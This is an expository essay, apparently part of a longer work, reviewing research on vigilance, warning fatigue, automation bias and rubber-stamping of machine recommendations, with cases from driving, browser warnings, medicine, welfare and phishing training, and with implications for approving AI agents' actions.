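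Investigators found that Uber's Arizona test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, Streetsblog USA reported. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Better engineering could therefore have greatly reduced the need for the operator to intervene at the last second.

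Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The crash fits Jerison and Pickett's explanation best, since sensitivity and criterion hardly matter when a person is looking at the console rather than the road. The crash is weaker evidence that attention declines over time, because nineteen minutes is less than Mackworth's first half hour and his volunteers had no phone to look at. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching.

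### Watching and approving are different tasks

An AI agent's approval prompts arrive at intervals, and each one stays on screen until the user answers it, so the user doesn't have to watch continuously. On Mackworth's clock, by contrast, anyone who looked away for a second could miss the skip. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline over time when the signal stays in view. Users can also take as long as they like over each prompt, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that control over the pace can improve vigilance. They also cite a study of mammogram reading, where the image stays in view too, that found no fall in sensitivity over time.

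We therefore can't use Mackworth's results to predict how many harmful commands a user will approve after half an hour. Users may well become less careful over a session of prompts, but only data on prompts can show how much. Repetition could also make them less careful, even without a long period of watching.

The laboratory results apply more directly to a user who lets an agent run without prompts and watches its output, ready to stop it. That user does much the same job as the operator in Tempe. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of laboratories, where someone else makes people keep watch. However, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving in which drivers got worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions where safety was at stake.

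## How repeated warnings lose their effect

People tend to look at a warning less carefully, and obey it less, the more often they see it. This decline is called *warning fatigue*, and an AI agent's approval prompts are likely to cause it because they are frequent and look much alike. At least three processes can lead to warning fatigue, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Habituation, distrust and interruption

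*Habituation* is the weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), the brain automatically compares each warning with a stored model of earlier ones and responds less if they match. People aren't aware of this, so they can't report it in a survey. The paper distinguishes habituation from habit, which is a learned action that brings a useful result, such as clicking "OK" because that has always closed the box.

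People can also learn that a particular warning is usually false. Someone who has dismissed twenty warnings without coming to harm has some reason to expect no harm from the next one. Researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect. People are judging how accurate the warnings are, and when the danger is rare, they are often right.

People sometimes ignore warnings because many arrive in the middle of another task. *Why people ignore security alerts up to 87% of the time* (Sophos, 2016) explains that people do worse when they attempt two tasks at once, even easy ones. In the research behind the 87% figure, holding messages back until a lull between tasks produced a marked improvement. Annoyance also plays a part. *Fear as a Complex Emotion* (Indiana University, 2025) summarises research on phone security notifications in which users who felt more irritated than afraid were more likely to reject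 the advice.

| Process | Can it affect the first warning? | What should restore the response |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Only if the warning resembles something familiar | A rest, or a warning that looks different |
| Learned distrust | Only if the user already distrusts similar warnings | Warnings that are true more often |
| Dismissing an interruption | Yes | A better moment |

Many older experiments can't distinguish between the reasons people ignore warnings, such as habituation and distrust. In a 2012 study by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Habituation or distrust could explain that answer equally well. To separate these causes, an experiment has to change the warning's appearance, accuracy or timing while holding the other two steady.

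### Warnings in a brain scanner

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports a study using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that.

To find out whether people recover overnight, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants rated the severity of 40 different warnings, seeing each one four times. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were *polymorphic*, meaning their appearance changed each time. One version had a symbol, one had a red background, one jiggled and one zoomed in.

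On the first day, people's eyes rested on about 9.1 points in each warning. By the fifth day, the number had fallen to 7.4. Each repeat within a day lowered it by about 0.25, so three repeats lowered it by about 0.75. A night without warnings restored 0.37, roughly half the day's loss. In the brain scans, recovery was significant on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth.

Tiredness can't easily explain this, because it should also have weakened the brain's response to the 20 new pictures of ordinary software that the researchers mixed in each day as a baseline.

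When the warnings' appearance changed, the number of fixations fell about a third more slowly within a day, and about a fifth more slowly across the week, than it did for unchanging warnings. People did not recover any better overnight. The participants were young adults lying in a scanner and looking at 260 images a day, with nothing at stake, so the experiment shows how attention changes but not whether anyone would have obeyed the warnings.

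### Three weeks with a risky app store

The same team built an online app store and told students that the researchers had no connection with it. Over 15 weekdays, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own Android phones. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They first had to pass a quiz on the four permissions, and were warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

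At the start, both groups of students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students who always saw the same warning screen refused only 55%, while those whose screen changed its appearance every time refused 76%.

Afterwards the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7, compared with 2 for the safe ones, so ignorance of the risk doesn't explain the decline. Rarity doesn't explain it either, since more than a third of the roughly five warnings they saw each day were for risky apps, a far higher share than most people see in ordinary life.

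The crying-wolf effect is harder to rule out, because nobody who installed a risky app suffered for it, and the students had three weeks to learn that the warnings meant nothing. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet the group with changing screens kept refusing far more apps. I think the reply works for the 21-point gap between the groups, because only the screens' appearance easily explains it.

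It doesn't cover the 11 points that the group with changing screens also lost, which could come from habituation, distrust or boredom with the job.

A day or more without warnings seemed to help here too. The odds of refusing a risky app were about twice as high afterwards, although that estimate was only just statistically significant.

### How ordinary notifications wear out rare warnings

People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. An analysis of about 40,000 Android users found that they received an average of 26 notifications a day. Software companies encourage developers to give all such messages a consistent look. If a rare security warning shares that look, people's weakened response to everyday notifications can carry over to it. Psychologists call this *generalisation*.

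In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a small box showed their score and they had to click "continue". Some people saw a fake security warning after the first picture, before any score boxes. Others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 boxes.

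Two of the warnings resembled the score box. About 25% of people granted a request for their location when it came early, and about 46% did when it came late. For a request to install a browser add-on, the share rose from about 25% to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share did not rise significantly for two messages that looked different from the score box, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet that could run code. As a check for fatigue, some people saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they responded no faster late in the task than early on.

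The result is consistent with generalisation, but the four messages differed in content as well as appearance, and people may find a request for their location less alarming than an unexpected program. Only about 3% of people saved the program at either point, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable change.

*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports two field experiments and a functional MRI experiment. Habituation to notifications again carried over to security warnings, but warnings that looked different or required a different action from the user resisted it. According to the paper, the carry-over may affect even people who can consciously tell a warning from a notification.

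People can miss a new message when the box it appears in looks the same as before, as a permission prompt does with every new command. In a 2013 online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people dismissed the same box many times in quick succession, and then its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

### What millions of browser warnings show

Browser warnings are the best-measured case, and the early laboratory results were poor. In 2008 Serge Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people who thought they were in a study of online shopping. Of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which didn't stop them using the page, 90% fell for the attack. Internet Explorer's blocking warning cut that to 45%, and Firefox's blocking warning cut it by the same amount again, to zero.

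In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues tested certificate warnings, which browsers show when they can't confirm a secure connection to the right website. When 100 people tried to reach their own bank, 90% clicked through the warning in Internet Explorer 7 and in Firefox 2, but only 55% did in Firefox 3, which had a redesigned warning. People also remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer when the risk was different.

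Laboratory experiments probably exaggerate the problem. When another team repeated Sunshine's experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through the warnings, because they felt safe there or wanted to complete the task.

In 2013, Chrome and Firefox recorded how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings. The *click-through rate* is the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the page.

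| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| Certificate problem | 33% | 70% |

The figures cover only people who shared usage statistics, and Firefox's certificate figure comes from a test version. Still, users of both browsers obeyed at least three-quarters of the warnings about malicious software and phishing, which contradicts the common belief that everyone ignores warnings. Technical skill didn't seem to help. Linux users, who are probably more expert than average, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users.

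Certificate warnings did worst, and they were also the least reliable. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered false warnings because they were misconfigured. This pattern suggests that users had learned to distrust the warnings. Habituation may also have played a part, because Chrome users dismissed the most common type of certificate warning more often and more quickly than the rarer types. About half of the click-throughs for that type came within 1.7 seconds. But people also have more chances to learn that a common warning is false, so these figures can't separate habituation from learned distrust.

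The gap between Firefox's and Chrome's click-through rates is partly due to Firefox being able to remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone obeys a warning on one site but visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox would record one click-through out of two warnings, or 50%, while Chrome would record nine out of ten, or 90%.

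Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning and tested the parts separately in 2014. Users obeyed 31% of warnings with the old text and design, 32% with simpler text in the old design, and 58% with the simpler text in a new design. The new design had a bright blue button for going back to safety and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". After the general release, the share of warnings users obeyed rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

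Little of the improvement came from better understanding. Google asked people whether ignoring the warning might give them malicious software or let a hacker read their email. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 38% with the old text to 49% with the new text, about what guessing would produce. Google also couldn't tell which warnings in its field test were true, so some of the extra obedience kept people away from harmless sites.

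How often people saw the warnings probably explains why the redesign had a lasting effect while the app store experiment showed a steep decline. Most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, while the students saw about five permission screens a day. Habituation needs repetition, so it is likely to be a bigger problem for AI agents' approval prompts than for browser warnings.

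*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings as they encountered them. Users had many reasons for obeying a warning or continuing past it, and these depended on the situation. No single failure, such as habituation, dominated.

### Consent dialogs and phone permissions

Requests for consent are much more frequent than browser warnings, and they usually interrupt something the user has already decided to do. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied a consent dialog for 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice look voluntary reduced consent. People were more likely to accept when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, which they had clicked past for years. More than half answered within eight seconds,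 too quickly to have read the whole dialog. Böhme and Köpsell suggested that the automatic response to licence agreements "seems to spill over" to decisions about privacy and safety, an effect the Batman experiment later tested.

Android phones used to show a list of permissions before every installation. Felt and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list when installing an app. In an accompanying online survey, just 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Habituation was only part of the problem, since even someone who read every list carefully might not have understood it. The students in the app store experiment had an easier task because the researchers had told them exactly which permissions to refuse.

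### Drug alerts and the meaning of an override

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for instance because the patient is allergic to the drug or it interacts with another. Doctors usually override these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

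Many of these overrides are correct. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, or may have accepted a small risk to treat a serious illness. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate.

The most useful comparison is between types of alert. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts, and experts judged a sample of the overrides.

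| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but out of every 1,000 alerts of each type, they wrongly overrode about 60 allergy alerts and nearly 690 kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference.

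The problem gets worse as true warnings get rarer. The filter in the earlier example raised 5,085 warnings, of which 90 were true. A user who judged every warning correctly would override the 4,995 false ones, or 98.2%, while a user who never read the warnings would override 100%. Their override rates would differ by less than two percentage points, although the first user would stop every flagged danger and the second would stop none. Click-through rates and the share of an AI agent's actions that users approve have the same problem.

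Measuring correctness takes more work, because someone has to establish which warnings were true. In hospitals, experts have to read patients' records, and they may disagree. An appropriate override also doesn't prove that the doctor considered the alert. A doctor who dismisses every allergy alert unread will usually be right, but will also dismiss an alert for a patient whose last reaction was nearly fatal.

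## Why reviewers approve what a machine recommends

Doctors override most drug alerts, but reviewers who receive a finished recommendation often accept it even when it is wrong. Both responses are the quickest way to carry on, because an alert interrupts a decision the doctor has already made, while a recommendation supplies a decision that the reviewer only has to approve. *Rubber-stamping* means approving without a review that could have changed the decision.

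### How a review turns into a rubber stamp

The clerk in the benefits office sees the words "probable fraud" before opening the file, and so starts reading with fraud already in mind. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives, even if it is wrong. Researchers often measure the pull of advice like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

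A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a pathologist thinks 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to make estimates from 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with AI predictions. The AI's prediction counted for nearly as much in the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew when time was short. Giving good advice half the weight can be sensible, since two independent estimates are usually better than one, but giving wrong advice the same weight is a problem. A clerk who never forms an independent view has nothing to weigh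 the advice against, so some designers make people decide before they see it.

Checking a recommendation also takes longer than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

A clerk may have to write down a reason or ask a supervisor before rejecting a machine's recommendation, but can usually approve one without giving a reason. Reviewers may also be blamed more for a mistake if they disagreed with the machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people, who judged a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers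 medical liability perception* adds that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable who had agreed with the AI. In a follow-up experiment, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, and 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice.

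Finally, the clerk seldom learns which approvals were mistakes. A claimant who loses a payment may not appeal, and any appeal may go to another office. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research finding that people rely less on an algorithm after they have seen it repeat a mistake. If the clerk never hears about the mistakes, every approval seems correct, and checking seems more and more like a waste of time.

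### Complacency and automation bias

People often use "complacency" and "automation bias" to mean the same thing. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias is giving too much weight to the system's recommendation. A complacent clerk doesn't open a flagged file because forty other claims are waiting. A clerk with automation bias may open it, find a payslip that explains the suspicious income, and confirm the fraud flag anyway.

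Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the clerk stops an honest claimant's payment. In an *error of omission*, the person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the clerk lets a fraudulent claim through.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Both affect experts as well as novices. In an experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays), readers' median hit rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave cancers the all-clear, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time, so some may never have seen the evidence that would have contradicted the AI.

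Not all such errors come from laziness. Alberdi et al. (2009) argued that "complacency" often seems the natural explanation for mistakes that really come from complicated reasoning under uncertainty. If a program has usually been right, a person reading a scan has some reason to doubt their own judgement. A change of mind can also result from a proper review. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changing a rating after seeing AI output. Some said the output had helped them notice something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason.

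### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

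Two later experiments also compared doctors by experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. They deliberately made some estimates wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

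| Experiment | What the figures compare | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings with right advice, then with wrong advice | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |
| Aneurysm study | Scans rated normal without AI, then with a false AI finding | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct treatment plans with right advice, then with wrong advice | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |

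Experience helped in all three studies, though the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment still lost 37 points. The first and last rows overstate the harm because their starting figures include the benefit of correct advice. The samples are also small, with 30 readings behind each figure for the aneurysm scans. The trainees read descriptions of images rather than the images themselves.

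Dratsch's fake product was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the results directly to practice. Better software would make fewer wrong suggestions, but readers might miss a larger share of them if the prevalence effect holds here.

On a five-point scale, the junior doctors' median confidence was 4 for the correct risk estimates and 3 for the wrong ones, while the senior trainees' confidence fell from 5 to 1. The junior doctors therefore had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but they often followed them anyway, and their share of correct plans in cancer cases fell from 92% to 48%.

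Teaching people about AI doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose version of ChatGPT contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those whose version had none. All of them had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped.

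Rosbach and colleagues used a stricter test, counting only experts who had been right alone and then switched to a wrong answer. The rate was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range of earlier medical studies. Time pressure didn't make the switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

### Is the pair better than the machine alone?

A reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but also overturns a share w of its right answers. The reviewer then changes the overall accuracy by

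c × e − w × (1 − e)

If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of those, the gain disappears once the reviewer also overturns 5.6% of the right answers. If the machine is wrong in only 1% of cases, the gain disappears once the reviewer overturns about 0.5% of them. A reviewer who reduces the errors of a weak machine could therefore increase the errors of a more accurate one.

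In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

When people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI, with an effect size of 0.54. One set of experiments produced both outcomes using the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good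 at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

The comparison is relevant to last human checks because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. It shows that adding a reviewer does not guarantee better decisions, but not that removing the reviewer would be safe. Researchers picked the better performer after seeing the results, whereas an office has to know in advance whether its clerks or its software will do better. When the two are about equal, luck alone will put one ahead, which raises the score that the human and AI together have to beat.

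Average performance can also look good despite the rare disasters that a last check is meant to stop, because most accuracy scores count a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence. The analysis may also contain errors, since it was highly automated and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

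An organisation might send people only the cases the machine is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, of which the AI had answered 76 wrongly. Seeing the AI's output raised people's accuracy by 17 points on the questions it had got right, but made no significant difference on those it had got wrong. People who saw the output adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not, so they weren't much of a safeguard against its mistakes.

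### Approval in practice: Poland and Cigna

In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A clerk at the job centre asked each person a set of questions, and a program calculated the profile from the answers. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in 0.58% of cases, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

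As with drug alerts, the rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers checked, but it is hard to believe that a short questionnaire suited more than 99% of people. Critics of the system pointed to clerks' lack of time, their fear of trouble with supervisors and their belief that the computer was objective. Clerks could also have influenced the result earlier by how they recorded the answers, which the 0.58% would not include. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

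The American health insurer Cigna used a program to check patients' tests against a list of those the company would pay for under each diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent a minute on each request.

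Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process sped up payment for routine claims and didn't deny anyone care, because the review came after the treatment. That answers a charge of withholding treatment, but a patient could still be left with the bill. Cigna didn't explain in its reply how a doctor could judge a medical file in 1.2 seconds. For simple mismatches on a list, a doctor may have had little to judge, in which case the signature added almost nothing to the program's decision. ProPublica reported that company documents estimated only about 5% of patients would appeal. At that rate, most mistakes would never have come back to the doctor who signed.

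### Reviewers who resisted the machine

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They answer calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide which cases to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that scored each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave cases with the most serious predictions uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the program incorrect data, making some of the scores wrong.

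De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with those the program should have calculated. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the program had underestimated and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have noticed danger that was missing from the score. Social workers who then visited the families also offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others.

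The workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases shown with the top-level warning, and 57% of those that shouldn't have had one. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the program's corrected score as correct, although the program could be wrong about a family even with the right data.

Radiologists have resisted wrong AI advice too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had radiologists review mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist raised the share of cases they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Overall accuracy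 was still lower when the AI read first, because it raised more false alarms. At least one author is affiliated with the AI's maker.

The second readers corrected 213 of the 446 errors made by both kinds of first reader combined, and introduced 68 new ones. They were best at catching AI mistakes that looked obvious to a radiologist. They removed 63% of the false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign lumps.

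In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, heart specialists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI model's responses, and doctors overseeing the model usually caught them. The doctors could also question the model about a doubtful statement, and it would correct itself.

Resisting a machine's advice helps only when the advice is bad. Sossavi's second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that doctors who could use a language model did little better than those who could not. The median scores were 76% and 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, while the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the doctors may have rejected good answers, and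 others may have asked poor questions.

The Allegheny workers had evidence that didn't depend on the faulty score, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data. Dratsch's radiologists had independent evidence too, the mammogram itself, but the less experienced ones still followed the wrong advice about four times in five. The Allegheny workers also knew how to read their evidence, because they had made the same decisions without a score. Cigna's doctors presumably had the medical knowledge but spent no time applying it. The Polish clerks had the claimant in front of them, but they had little time and, by some accounts, worried about what a supervisor would think.

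De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the program gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have satisfied the workers enough that they stopped looking at the original records. The episode wasn't an experiment, so we can't tell from it which of these conditions mattered most.

### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the abilities its human supervisors need. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person in charge of whatever the machine can't do. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises her point about monitoring: automation leaves people with the role they are worst at. She also argued that supervisors lose their skill at the task because they rarely use it or see the results. When something goes wrong, they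 have to take over a task they are out of practice at, probably in an unusually difficult situation.

Even a clerk who only approves decisions has to know roughly what the right one would be to recognise a wrong recommendation. Bainbridge also noted that it is contradictory to give decisions to a computer because people's judgement isn't good enough, and then ask people to check those decisions. If the computer and the person checking it disagree, it is unclear why anyone should side with the person.

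A Polish study of colonoscopy, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, offers a partial test. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered four centres that had introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the video. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they continued to do some without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

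Bainbridge would have predicted the fall, but other changes could have contributed. Examinations with the AI also found adenomas in fewer patients than before (25.3%), although such tools usually raise detection. The patients may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier, since the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have kept the skill but become used to waiting for the AI's marks, which would be closer to complacency. Patients examined without the AI would be worse off either way, but doctors could probably recover the habit of searching sooner than a lost skill.

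Bainbridge expected the loss to become more serious with time, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the work by hand and their successors would not have. The Allegheny workers belonged to the first generation. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who started after the program arrived would be as good at catching its errors. The county could test this by comparing how workers hired before and after August 2016 respond to wrong scores.

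## What field trials of phishing training found

In *phishing*, an attacker sends a message that seems to come from a trustworthy sender to trick someone into giving away a password, opening a harmful file or doing something else unsafe. Email filters miss some of these messages, so employers try to teach their staff to catch the rest. Many employers are legally required to provide security training, as US healthcare organisations are.

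Employers usually combine simulated attacks with an annual course of videos and a quiz. In a simulated attack, the company sends its staff a fake phishing email, or *lure*, and records who clicks the link. With *embedded training*, the link leads to a page that tells the employee about the mistake and explains how to recognise phishing.

### Why early studies looked promising

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues proposed embedded training in 2007. They reasoned that people learn best when they make a real decision and get immediate feedback. In laboratory role-plays, people who received the training got better at identifying phishing emails and remembered the lessons for at least several days.

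*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why these results might not carry over to an office. First, laboratory volunteers pay attention to the training because they came for it, and in one experiment they spent 15 minutes on it. Second, some early studies in real organisations, including one of Kumaraguru's, tracked click rates over time without an untrained group for comparison, so a drop in clicks could have come from the training or from a less convincing later email.

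A 2014 experiment by Deanna Caputo and colleagues had a randomly chosen control group. Over three rounds of simulated attacks, trained and untrained employees clicked at about the same rate.

### More clicks after training

The first very large trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), had a worse result. Over 15 months, a company whose business includes logistics, finance and transport sent eight simulated attacks to each of 14,733 employees. Only a randomly chosen half saw a training page if they fell for an attack, for example by entering a password.

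The half with the training page clicked 3,593 times, on about 6.1% of the emails, and the half without it clicked 3,087 times, on about 5.2%. The half with the page also went on to do something dangerous, such as submitting a password, 27% more often.

The researchers suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the employees who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe. The evidence is weak, because only 151 people completed the questionnaire. The trial also tested only a voluntary page, which employees could close without reading.

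Warnings worked much better in the same trial. The third of employees who saw no warnings clicked on about 10.1% of the simulated attacks. The third who saw a short warning above each one clicked on about 3.6%, and the third who saw a longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion clicked on about 3.3%. But the company put these warnings only on its own simulated attacks, so employees never saw a false one and may have learned that a warning meant a test. In ordinary use, some warnings would be false, and people would probably start to ignore them.

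### Eight months at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California. In 2023 it sent each of them one simulated attack a month for eight months, using ten different lures in all. It had randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an ordinary "page not found" error. The other four groups got different training pages:

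| | General advice | Advice about the email they had just clicked on |
|---|---|---|
| Page of text | Group 2 | Group 4 |
| Interactive questions | Group 3 | Group 5 |

Averaged over the ten lures, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference is statistically significant, but the choice of lure affected click rates far more than training did, as the selected results show. The figures for trained staff are averages of the four trained groups.

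| Subject of the email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
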